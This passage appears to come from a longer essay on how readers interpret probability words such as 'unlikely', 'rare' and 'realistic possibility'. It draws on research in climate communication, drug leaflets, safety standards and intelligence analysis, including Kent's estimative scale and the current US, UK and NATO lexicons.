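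They also ran a role-playing experiment in which people had to decide whether to evacuate an area at risk of a landslide. Participants were less likely to miss a necessary evacuation when the warning used positive wording. They also trusted positive wording more and, after a wrong decision, placed less blame on the people who had provided the information. However, they considered negative wording more useful for deciding. Fewer missed evacuations aren't enough to show that positive wording leads to better decisions. Wording that makes people more cautious could also cause more unnecessary evacuations, so which wording is better depends on how harmful each mistake is.

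### What else readers infer from "unlikely"

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, tested whether negative wording also suggests that scientists disagree. They ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants in total. In the first, 301 UK residents did four tasks, each with one of four phrases picked at random:

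| Wording | Mean reading (%) | Standard deviation | Gave a reason against the event | Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | Chose an outcome outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 18.7 | 13.3 | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 17.7 | 10.9 | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| A small probability | 15.1 | 8.2 | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| A small possibility | 15.3 | 9.3 | 21% | 22% | 23% |

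A lower suggested probability does not explain why "unlikely" directs attention away from an event, since "unlikely" had the highest average reading of the four. The gap was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was in a second experiment with 481 people, where "unlikely" averaged 23.9% and "a small possibility" 19.4%.

The standard deviations fit an earlier finding by Smithson and colleagues (2012) that readers disagree more about what negative phrases mean than about what positive ones mean. Some of the extra spread for "unlikely" may come from its higher average, because answers close to zero have little room to vary.

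The last column comes from a task in which participants saw a graph of projected sea-level rise and completed a sentence such as "it is unlikely that the sea level will rise by...". Most of those who saw "unlikely" named an amount outside the projected range. The second experiment used a simpler graph that showed how many climate models supported each amount. In that experiment, 60% of people who saw "unlikely" chose an amount that no model had produced, compared with 11% of those who saw "a small possibility". Participants who answered all three questions about the graph correctly chose extreme amounts just as often as the rest, so the choices weren't due to misreading the graph.

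People say that "unlikely" means about 20% when asked for a number, but most choose something that never happened in any of the models when asked for an example. A best estimate therefore misses part of what the word brings to mind, and a reader told that a severe outcome is "unlikely" may picture something more far-fetched than the writer intended.

People have some reason to hear disagreement in a negative phrase. Juanchich and colleagues cite an experiment in which speakers tended to describe a 30% probability as "unlikely" when somebody had just estimated 50%, but as "a chance" when the earlier estimate was 10%. Their first experiment asked participants to imagine scientists in a televised round-table discussion, where "unlikely" could easily sound like a reply to a colleague.

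The researchers therefore put the phrases into newspaper headlines and asked 414 people how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree. People still gave lower numbers for "unlikely". The gap was more than one standard deviation for a headline about rising temperatures in Australia, but about a fifth of a standard deviation for a headline about declining rainfall in Africa.

In a further experiment, 802 people each read one of four statements from the climate panel about the chance of global warming reaching 3 °C. On average, participants thought that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree that this was "unlikely", 59 that there was "a small probability" of it, and 62 that there was "a 10–33% probability". The average was only 40 for the reversed statement, that warming was "likely" not to reach 3 °C.

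These answers may partly reflect participants' own views about the climate. Someone who expects 3 °C of warming will probably assume that many scientists expect it too and would reject the word "unlikely". The sixth experiment, with 873 people, fits this explanation. For temperature, the wording affected perceived agreement when the projected warming was lower than participants expected, but not when it was higher. However, the same person should also think that scientists would reject "10–33%", and that statement had the highest perceived agreement. So the word itself seems to matter, unless participants assumed that scientists would endorse anything with numbers in it.

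The numeric range also influenced what participants focused on. When asked which possibility the statement drew their attention to, 79% of those who saw "10–33%" said it was the possibility that warming might reach 3 °C, compared with 75% for "a small probability" and 34% for "unlikely". Replacing "unlikely" with a number may therefore change what readers focus on as well as how precisely they understand the probability.

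It is less clear that the wording changes how worried people are. Concern hardly differed between the four statements about 3 °C, but in the sixth experiment people were less concerned after "unlikely" than after "a small probability". One participant in the earlier experiment suggested that negative wording could itself cause alarm, because it might sound like a denial that the problem was serious.

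Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive wording for low-probability outcomes that have scientific support. They would keep "unlikely" for claims that readers can safely dismiss, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. This is good advice for a writer who wants readers to prepare for an event. But a risk register contains both kinds of low-probability event, and an assessor who chooses the wording case by case also tells readers which ones to take seriously.

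### Writers who want to persuade

In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) studied what happens when a writer gains from misleading the reader. In their first study, 500 "senders" each learned the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and described it to a "receiver", who had to guess it. About half of the senders wrote a message with a number, picked one of 13 words for a second message, and then said which of the two they would prefer to send. A sender was sometimes more likely to earn a bonus if the receiver guessed accurately, and at other times if the receiver guessed high or guessed low.

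When senders were paid for an accurate guess, they preferred the word 14% of the time. This rose to 35% when they were paid for a high guess and 40% when they were paid for a low one. After adjusting for differences between senders and between probabilities, the researchers estimated an average increase of 25 percentage points. In their second study, academic researchers described the size of an effect from a research paper to policymakers, and the increase was 29 percentage points. A University of Warwick summary of the research gives these experts' shares as 12.5% when the goal was accuracy and 41% when it was persuasion. The use of words therefore more than doubled in the first study and roughly tripled in the second.

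The likely reason is that people don't like to lie outright. Suppose the true chance is 57% and the sender wants the receiver to guess high. Writing "66%" would be false, but "probable" is defensible, even though the average respondent in Kucharski's quiz would take it to mean 71%. The messages fit this explanation. When senders benefited from a high guess, 26% of the numbers they wrote were more than 3 percentage points too high, compared with 49% of the words, based on the numbers the senders later assigned to those words. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because 13 words can't match every probability exactly. On average, words were only slightly more slanted than numbers, and the extra slant came entirely from senders who preferred to send the word.

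In this study, people with better numerical skills were more likely to switch to words when they had a reason to persuade, which suggests that they weren't choosing words because they found numbers difficult. To test whether senders preferred words themselves or their vagueness, Thaler and colleagues gave the other half of the senders a choice between an exact number and a range 10 points wide, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". Senders chose the range 22% of the time when accuracy paid, 51% when a high guess paid and 54% when a low guess paid. If the true chance is 57%, "60 percent" is false, but "between 55 and 65 percent" is true and still makes the chance sound higher. A range can therefore let a writer slant an estimate without saying anything false, as a word can, and the ranges in official lists are often wider than 10 points.

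Receivers' guesses were about 23 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Half of the receivers knew what their sender stood to gain but didn't correct for it enough.

People can use vague words in good faith. Senders chose words about one time in seven even when they gained nothing by misleading anyone. They also knew the true chance almost exactly, which risk assessors rarely do. An assessor with only a rough idea of a probability has an honest reason to write "unlikely", and a reader who sees only the word can't tell that assessor from one who is playing down the risk.

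## Words for small probabilities: "rare", "remote" and "very unlikely"

A reader who takes a word to mean 10% when the writer meant 0.1% expects the event a hundred times as often as the writer does. If the word describes the chance of a harmful side effect among 20,000 patients, the reader expects about 2,000 people to be harmed and the writer expects about 20. The two differ by 9.9 percentage points, and ordinary readers can easily differ by more than that over "likely". Adding 9.9 points to a 50% chance, however, would raise the number harmed by only about a fifth, from 10,000 to 11,980.

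It therefore makes more sense to measure errors at the low end as ratios, by dividing the reader's number by the writer's. Reading 0.1% as 10% is an error of a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude. Near the top of the scale, the ratio can be calculated from the chance that the event doesn't happen. Someone who reads 99.9% as 90% takes that chance to be 10% instead of 0.1%, which is also an error of two orders of magnitude.

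The ratio matters for decisions because people often use words such as "rare" for harms that would cost far more than preventing them. Suppose a precaution costs a hundredth as much as the harm it would prevent. It is worth taking if the chance of harm is above 1%, so the reader who believes 10% should take it and the writer who believes 0.1% should not. If they believed 50% and 59.9%, which are also 9.9 percentage points apart, both should take it.

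A ratio can also mislead people who don't know the original risk. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, describe a British scare in 1995, when media reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, so the risk had gone from about 1.4 to about 2.8 in 10,000, both of which are "rare" under the European rules for drug leaflets.

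### The European labels for side effects

Those rules date from 1998, when European Commission guidelines sorted side effects into five labelled frequency bands. "Very common" means at least 10% of patients who take the drug, "common" 1–10%, "uncommon" 0.1–1%, "rare" 0.01–0.1% and "very rare" less than 0.01%. The bands specify no time span. In *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) trace the scheme to an international working group in 1995 and note that it had no empirical basis. By 2012, 76% of the leaflets for the 50 most frequently dispensed medicines in England and Wales used these labels.

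*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 24 studies in which members of the public put numbers on a total of 145 such words. The table compares the review's pooled averages with the official bands. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Label | Official band | Average reading | Points above the top of the band | Times too high |
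|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 48.7 | 6–59 |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 16.6 | 18–176 |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 9.9 | 100–1,000 |

The error is smallest for "rare" and largest for "common" when measured in percentage points, but the order reverses when it is measured as a ratio. A reader who takes "rare" to mean 10% overestimates the probability by a factor of 100 if the true figure is at the top of the band (0.1%) and by a factor of 1,000 if it is at the bottom (0.01%).

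The figure for "rare" comes from seven studies, whose averages ranged from 7% to 21%. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 80%. A few very high answers can raise such an average a lot, as they can for "impossible". If nine people read "rare" as 0.1% and one reads it as 50%, the average is about 5%. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude instead of percentages, is about 0.2%.

Most people overestimated "rare" and "very rare" risks when Webster and colleagues surveyed 1,003 adults aged 18 to 65, who matched the population of England in age, gender, region and working status. Participants imagined a leaflet that described a side effect with one of 19 labels and estimated how many out of 10,000 people taking the drug would get it. For "rare", 70% gave a number above the official band, 22% were within it and 8% were below it. For "very rare", 88% were too high, although that test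 was strict because the band stops at 1 in 10,000, so the only correct whole numbers were 0 and 1.

The typical error in this survey was probably smaller than the pooled averages suggest. For each low-probability label, including "rare", more than 60% of the people asked about a mild side effect answered between 11 and 1,000 out of 10,000. The official band for "rare" ends at 10 out of 10,000, so these answers for "rare" ranged from just above the band to 100 times its upper limit.

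Professionals did little better. For *Comprehension of the description of side effects in drug information leaflets*, Ziegler, Hadlak and colleagues (2013) sent questionnaires to 1,000 German doctors, pharmacists and lawyers, about 600 of whom replied. Only 0.9% of the doctors, 1.9% of the pharmacists and 0.7% of the lawyers gave a figure for "rare" side effects that matched the official one. According to DocCheck's report on the survey, the typical answer was 3% among pharmacists and 5% among doctors and lawyers. Five per cent is 50 to 500 times too high. The researchers suggested bringing the definitions closer to everyday language, but a spokesman for the German drug regulator defended the existing scheme.

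It isn't clear which everyday words people would take to mean less than 0.1%, the upper limit of the "rare" band. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which the two lowest-rated expressions were "rarely" (7.5%) and "almost never" (9.9%). In Kucharski's quiz, "almost no chance" averaged 3.9%, still 39 times that limit. A regulator could redefine "rare" as 5–10%, but would then have no familiar word for a side effect that harms one patient in 5,000.

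People do much better when they start from the number. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, Cheung, Wee and Thumboo (2010) gave patients frequencies and asked them to choose among the European labels. Most called 1 in 200 "common" and 1 in 4,000 "uncommon", where the official labels are "uncommon" and "rare". These answers were off by one band, or roughly a factor of ten, and patients agreed reasonably well with the official labels for more extreme frequencies. To choose from a short list of ordered words, people only have to work out which frequencies are higher than others, whereas readers who see "rare" in a leaflet also have to supply the size of the number.

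### Whether the misreading changes decisions

Büchter and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials that compared words with numbers in drug leaflets, all run by two British groups led by Dianne Berry and Peter Knapp. In one of the trials, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) described side effects to 120 patients on statins, using either words or numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) reports that patients who read "rare" estimated the chance at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who read the equivalent number. Even the second estimate is at least 21 times too high, so the word explains only part of the error.

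Later experiments found the same difference with other drugs. Knapp, Gardner and colleagues (2009), in *Perceived risk of medicine side effects in users of a patient information website*, asked 148 users of a cancer website to imagine taking a chemotherapy drug and 137 to imagine taking ibuprofen. For both drugs, words produced higher estimates than percentages or frequencies did.

Some of the trials also asked people to rate, on a six-point scale, how likely they would be to take the drug or keep taking it. Those who saw numbers gave higher ratings, by 1.45 points for very common side effects, 0.90 for common ones and 0.39 for rare ones. The result for "rare" comes from a single comparison, and its margin of error runs from 0.02 to 0.76, so the effect could be negligible. Nearly all the participants were imagining a drug they hadn't been prescribed, and no trial tracked what people actually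 took.

These results suggest that a patient's willingness to take a drug depends more on the error in percentage points than on the ratio. In the pooled trials, words raised the estimated probability by 35 points for common side effects and by 10 for rare ones, and the effect on willingness was also larger for the common ones. We should expect this if the side effects are equally bad, because the expected harm is the probability multiplied by the severity. An extra 35 points of nausea risk therefore matters more than an extra 10. Misreading "rare" should matter more when the side effect is a seizure, because each extra point then adds much more expected harm.

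People read "rare" as less probable when the side effect is severe. Among Webster and colleagues' participants, 78% of those asked about headaches or nausea overestimated "rare", compared with 61% of those asked about seizures or difficulty breathing. The pooled averages in Andreadis and colleagues' review are 14% for mild events and 10% for severe ones, but these are imprecise, and the difference could be due to chance. Some studies of medical statements have found the opposite effect of severity. Webster and colleagues suggest that headaches seem more likely than seizures because they are easier to recall. Readers may also know that headaches are more common and interpret "rare" accordingly.

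### Why people read these words so high

People tend to read extreme probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended, but this tendency doesn't fully explain an average estimate of 10% for a word officially capped at 0.1%.

"Rare" and "common" may belong to a different scale from "likely" and "unlikely", one that describes how often something happens across many cases rather than how probable a single event is. A person might call a bird rare because other birds are much more numerous, without having a percentage in mind. Similarly, a reader who imagines that most side effects affect 40% of patients could consider one that affects 10% "rare".

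Webster and colleagues tested this in part by including labels built on "common", "likely" and "chance". The answers for "uncommon", "unlikely" and "low chance" were nearly identical, so replacing a frequency word with a single-event word made little difference. The pooled averages in Andreadis and colleagues' review were also close, at 17.6% for "uncommon" and 17.7% for "unlikely". However, Webster and colleagues asked participants to convert every label into a number of people out of 10,000, which may have led participants to treat single-event words as frequencies too.

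*How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?* (2017) also reports how likely the same participants thought they were to get a side effect themselves. Only 5.8% thought they were likely or very likely to get a "rare" one. So people whose numbers are far too high may still understand that a rare side effect probably won't affect them. However, this part of the survey showed the official number beside the word, which may have lowered their expectations.

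Webster and colleagues suggest that people sort all such labels into "likely" and "not likely" and ignore finer distinctions. This fits their survey, where adding "very" made little difference. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the pooled average for "uncommon" is well above the one for "rare", and Cheung and colleagues' patients used different labels for 1 in 200 and 1 in 4,000.

Lack of experience may also play a part. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* considers a doctor who gives a vaccine that causes a seizure in 2 out of 10,000 children, which makes the seizure "rare" on the European scale. The chance of seeing at least one case in *n* vaccinations is 1 − 0.9998^*n*, which reaches 50% only after 3,466 vaccinations, or more than 17 years at 200 a year. For a 99% chance, the doctor would need to give 23,024 vaccinations.

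This explains why daily work doesn't correct a misreading, but not why the misreading is too high, since someone who has never seen a case might just as well guess zero. None of the studies above tested this explanation directly. The German survey doesn't help much, because doctors who prescribe a drug rarely see its rare side effects either. Poor education doesn't seem to be the main cause. Webster and colleagues found no clear link between overestimating "rare" and either education or difficulty reading leaflets, and all their demographic and psychological measures together explained less than 9% of the variation in answers for that word.

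The answer scale is a third possible explanation. Someone who answers in whole percentages from 0 to 100 can't choose a number between 0 and 1%, where all the probabilities officially called "rare" lie. To answer 0.05%, a person has to think of using decimals, and most people prefer round numbers.

Webster and colleagues asked for a number out of 10,000 partly to avoid this problem, but 70% of their participants still overestimated "rare", so a coarse scale can't be the only cause. The available answers can still strongly affect the result, though. Andreadis and colleagues report that when Graham and colleagues (2009) asked 262 breast cancer patients to choose among frequencies from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, 58% chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare". That frequency is within the official band and is a thousandth of the pooled average from other studies.

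The patients couldn't answer 10%, so this doesn't prove that they understood the word as the regulators do. They may have picked the lowest option because "rare" sounded like the lowest kind of risk. Similarly, a person with a scale from 0 to 100 may pick 5 or 10 because it is near the bottom. The best test would be to randomly assign people to different answer scales for the same word. Webster and colleagues called for such a comparison.

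### Official meanings of the lowest labels

The organisations that define these words don't agree on them either. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, gives example probabilities for a hazard occurring during the life of a single item, such as one aircraft. "Remote" is between one in a million and one in a thousand, and "improbable" is below one in a million. The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the main emergencies the country could face, uses numbered bands. In the 2025 edition, the lowest band covers probabilities below 0.2% over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious attacks.

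The lowest label on the UN climate panel's scale is "exceptionally unlikely", which means 0–1%. British intelligence guidance uses "remote chance" for anything up to about 5%, and the American guidance defines "remote" as 1–5% but "improbable" as 20–45%. These scales don't specify a time span, so writers have to state one in each sentence.

| Label or band | Probability | Time span or unit |
|---|---|---|
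| Improbable (MIL-STD-882E) | below 0.0001% | life of one item |
| Remote (MIL-STD-882E) | 0.0001–0.1% | life of one item |
| Very rare (European drug leaflets) | below 0.01% | per patient |
| Rare (European drug leaflets) | 0.01–0.1% | per patient |
| Lowest band (UK National Risk Register) | below 0.2% | five years, or two for attacks |
| Exceptionally unlikely (UN climate panel) | 0–1% | set by each statement |
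| Remote chance (British intelligence) | up to about 5% | set by each statement |
| Rare (WSPS) | below 5% | next year |
| Improbable (US intelligence) | 20–45% | set by each statement |

Some of these differences are reasonable. A drug regulator has trial data on thousands of patients and can distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%, while an intelligence analyst judging whether a government will fall usually can't. Most of the lowest categories also have no lower limit, so an event in the climate panel's bottom category could be as unlikely as one in the defence standard's.

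Differences in time span and unit can make the comparison harder. The National Risk Register's lowest band has an upper limit of 0.2% over five years, or about 0.04% a year. The upper limit for "rare" in the WSPS guide is 125 times as high. In the defence standard, a hazard with a 0.05% chance over the life of one aircraft counts as "remote". In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the chance that it happens to at least one is about 39%, if the aircraft are independent. The standard has a separate description for fleets, in which a "remote" hazard can reasonably be expected to occur.

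"Improbable" means different things to an American safety engineer and an American intelligence analyst, whatever time span is chosen. The lowest probability the analyst may call "improbable" is 200,000 times the highest the engineer may. The average answer in Kucharski's quiz, 13.4%, was much closer to the analyst's usage.

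## The words intelligence analysts use for probability

In 1951, a group of senior American intelligence officials found that they didn't agree on what their own probability words meant. That March, they concluded in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that agreed to the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

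Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. This bothered him even more than the official's misreading, because the members had worked on the text together. The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth, and he began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of the others.

### Kent's table

Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, started with a rule about the word "possible". Analysts were to use it only for events that they could neither rule out nor give odds for, and never with a modifier, so they could no longer write "serious possibility".

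The two men then picked 11 phrases and tried to attach odds to each, but soon gave up. Their evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions, and readers would not have noticed them. They then started with the numbers instead and settled on five levels. The ranges in the last column follow from Kent's margins.

| Label | Probability | Margin (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 | 87–99% |
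| Probable | 75% | about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 | 2–12% |

The ranges leave 12–20% and 60–63% without a label. Kent also didn't follow the table exactly. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the table puts at 30%, but told readers that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four.

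In his footnotes, Kent raises two problems that a table can't solve. The first is that if an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance of something important, calling it "improbable" will probably sound more negative than the analyst intends. Psychologists later called this effect directionality. The second is double hedging. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" should mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. But writers who add "we believe" usually just want to sound modest, so Kent proposed that readers take the odds from "likely" alone.

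Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the idea. He called them "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". One poet told him that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. The poets also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which hint at odds when the evidence isn't strong enough for "probably". Kent considered this fudging. But he accepted their best argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

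The mathematicians weren't consistent with one another either. Photo-interpreters, who identified objects in aerial pictures, used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for roughly what he called "almost certain". Kent eventually dropped his plan to print the table in the back of every estimate.

### What analysts and officers thought the words meant

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by Wark, appeared alongside Kent's essay in the CIA's journal. Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts rated 41 expressions on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and the policy officers answered a shorter version of the survey. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

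Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed the test. The most common answer for "probably" was 75%, and nine in ten analysts answered within 10 points of it. For "unlikely", 80% of analysts answered within 10 points of 20%. "Serious possibility" failed. Its answers had two peaks, and only 49% were close to the most common answer, 60%.

This standard is loose at the low end. Two analysts who read "unlikely" as 10% and 30% both count as agreeing with the group, although one thinks the event is three times as likely as the other does. Wark also recorded any range as its midpoint, so an answer of 10% to 90% for "possibly" became 50%. That was the most common answer for the word, and some of the people recorded at 50% may have meant that they couldn't give odds at all.

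The policy officers tended to give lower numbers than the analysts. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, compared with 90% among the analysts. The differences were small, but they suggest that policymakers often took a warning to be slightly weaker than the analyst intended.

Wark asked people what they thought the words meant. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and colleagues, 1977) describes a test on people who already knew an official answer. Twenty-three NATO officers, ranging from squadron leader to lieutenant general, put numbers on sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", in which only the probability phrase changed. The officers were familiar with Kent's scale, but their answers didn't follow it. The group was small, and the officers' own views on Soviet intentions may have affected their numbers.

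### Two trials of numbers

In January 1976, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began printing percentages in some of its reports. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the trial to officials tired of phrases such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that year, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too. Each percentage gave the chance that a judgement was right. A letter from A to C beside it showed how much confidence the analyst had in the sources.

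The agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. The agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgement in one of its report series. The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for about two years after that.

Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the trial ended, but he thinks one of the most important reasons was that its main backers left. None of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 CIA study mentioned such experiments as an example to follow. One DIA analyst told Marchio that some staff had too little training and that the agency didn't consistently track the accuracy of its judgements. The trial therefore showed that some readers liked the numbers, but it didn't establish whether the numbers were accurate.

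From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had analysts at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, which were for senior government officials. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) reports that Barnes and David Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, then compared the forecasts with what had happened.

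Mandel, Barnes and Richards report in *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* that the main bias was underconfidence, which means giving probabilities too close to 50%. For example, events that an underconfident analyst puts at 70% might happen 85% of the time, and events at 30% might happen 15% of the time. A manager who knows this can ask analysts for probabilities further from 50%, or adjust the numbers before they reach the reader.

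Such a bias is harder to detect from words. If an analyst writes "likely" and the official range is 55–80%, the label counts as accurate as long as 55–80% of those events happen. An analyst who meant 60% each time could be wrong by nearly 20 points without anyone finding out. Some phrases can't be scored at all. Teigen notes that Barnes considered "it cannot be ruled out" and "risk remains" too vague to be useful.

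### The American, British and NATO lexicons

By the time the Canadian trial ended, the American agencies were already revising their rules. In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring the government to evaluate whether analysts properly expressed uncertainty or confidence in their judgements. The National Intelligence University attributes the law to the 9/11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

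From 2005, national estimates included a box that ranked labels from "remote" to "almost certainly" without giving them numbers. The box also included "we cannot rule out", reserved for improbable events with consequences serious enough to mention, so the phrase conveyed both likelihood and severity.

In 2011, a National Research Council panel urged intelligence analysts to use numerical probabilities whenever possible. The agencies instead adopted a table of probability words with numeric ranges. The table appears in ICD 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive on analysis (*Analytic Standards*, 2015).

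The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick. Its current wording comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the official page listed no later update as of June 2026. The NATO ranges below are from the alliance's 2016 doctrine, as Teigen reproduces them.

| United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | no separate label |
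| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Highly likely: above 90% |
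| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | no separate label |

Britain shares intelligence with its NATO allies, but British and NATO definitions of the same terms conflict. A British analyst who thinks an attack has an 85% chance will call it "highly likely", which means more than 90% at NATO. "Highly unlikely" means about 10–20% in Britain and less than 10% at NATO.

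American analysts can choose between two sets of labels. The directive strongly encourages them not to mix the two and requires a disclaimer if they do. Without one, a reader who sees "unlikely" on one page and "improbable" on the next might think the second risk is smaller.

Adjacent American ranges share endpoints, so every probability from 1% to 99% has a label, but a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". A revision from 19% to 21% also changes the word, and readers may think that something important has happened.

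The British scale has gaps between its ranges. The gaps matter little if analysts think in steps of five percentage points, because every multiple of five from 5% to 95% except 50% has exactly one label. "Realistic possibility" ends just below 50%, and "likely" starts at about 55%. An analyst who thinks a coup is as likely as not therefore has no label for that judgement and has to choose one that puts the probability above or below 50%.

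The American and British scales both exclude 0 and 100%. Kent's five levels did too, because he thought certainties and impossibilities didn't need an estimate. Excluding them makes sense for judgements based on incomplete evidence, but it makes the scales less useful for very small probabilities. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no label for a 1-in-1,000 risk.

### Likelihood and confidence

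An analyst can be sure that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might also put the chance of a coup at 50% because there is almost no information about it. One report of troop movements could raise the coup estimate to 80%, while the result of another toss would not change the estimate for the coin.

A likelihood label can't express this difference, so both governments have analysts state their confidence separately. British analysts rate it as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

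The American directive goes further and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The only reason it gives is to avoid confusion. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", for instance, may conclude that an attack is very unlikely, when the analyst may have meant that good evidence supports a 35% chance.

### How analysts read the official words

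In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested the seven British labels and the American "roughly even chance" on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw a diagram that linked 12 people to an insurgent group, with a label such as "highly likely" on each link. They then marked, on a scale from 0 to 100%, the chance that each person belonged to the group.

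The median answer was within 5 points of the middle of the official range for five of the British labels, but far from it for the other two. The median for "remote chance" was 30%, the same as for "unlikely", although the official range stops at about 5%. Answers for "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%. The median for "highly unlikely" was 10%, so the typical participant gave the lowest label on the scale a higher probability than the one above it. The participants were Dutch speakers reading English, and some may have paid more attention to "chance" than to "remote".

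"Realistic possibility" had a median of 60%, well above its official range, which is below 50%. Language probably isn't the main reason, because Kucharski's mostly British and American respondents gave it much the same number. A lexicon built from these readers' answers would put the phrase above 50%, although the UK government says that its terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

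Four of the labels appeared twice in the diagram, and participants gave the same number both times in 84% of cases. They could look back at their first answer, so this may overstate their consistency. But the highest and lowest answers for the same label were 64 points apart on average, so most of the variation was between people.

None of those participants had the official ranges beside the words. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment in which 1,202 people read a made-up intelligence report that used the NATO scale. Readers' numbers agreed with the scale better when the report gave the ranges, with or without the words, than when it gave only words. Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the American table.

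People outside government now read these labels too. Defence Intelligence, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, uses the yardstick in public updates on the war in Ukraine and has published a graphic to explain it. Anyone who sees an update without the graphic has to guess what "realistic possibility" means.

A lexicon can help the writer even if readers ignore it. The UK government points out that having one discourages sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like a judgement but don't contain one. An analyst who has to choose among seven labels must at least decide which is closest to their own view.

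### The argument over numbers

Many analysts object to numbers because they imply false precision. The UK government gives this as its reason for using words, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. Some analysts in the DIA trial also worried that a percentage could look more exact than the data, or their hunches, could justify.

One reply is that a number doesn't have to be exact. Mandel and Irwin suggest that analysts could drop the words and print only a range that reflects their own uncertainty. An official label can't reflect that uncertainty, because its range stays the same however much the analyst knows.

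The Canadian results also count against the objection. If the numbers had implied more knowledge than the analysts had, we would expect the analysts to have been overconfident, but they were underconfident. These results come from only one organisation, though, and they concern how accurate the numbers were, not how exact they looked to the officials who read them.

Analysts may also avoid numbers because they fear blame. If an analyst writes "30%" and the event happens, critics can quote that figure. Kent thought that he and his colleagues used phrases such as "serious possibility" partly to escape responsibility for a difficult judgement.

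However, a number can also protect the analyst. One event can't show that a 30% forecast was wrong, because three in ten such events should happen. If an analyst has made 100 forecasts of 30% and about 30 of the events occurred, that record is a good defence against complaints about any one of them. An analyst who has written "serious possibility" 100 times has no such record. But a minister surprised by an invasion may not care about the other 99 forecasts. Analysts who fear blame can also keep their forecasts near 50%, which may partly explain why the Canadian forecasts were underconfident.

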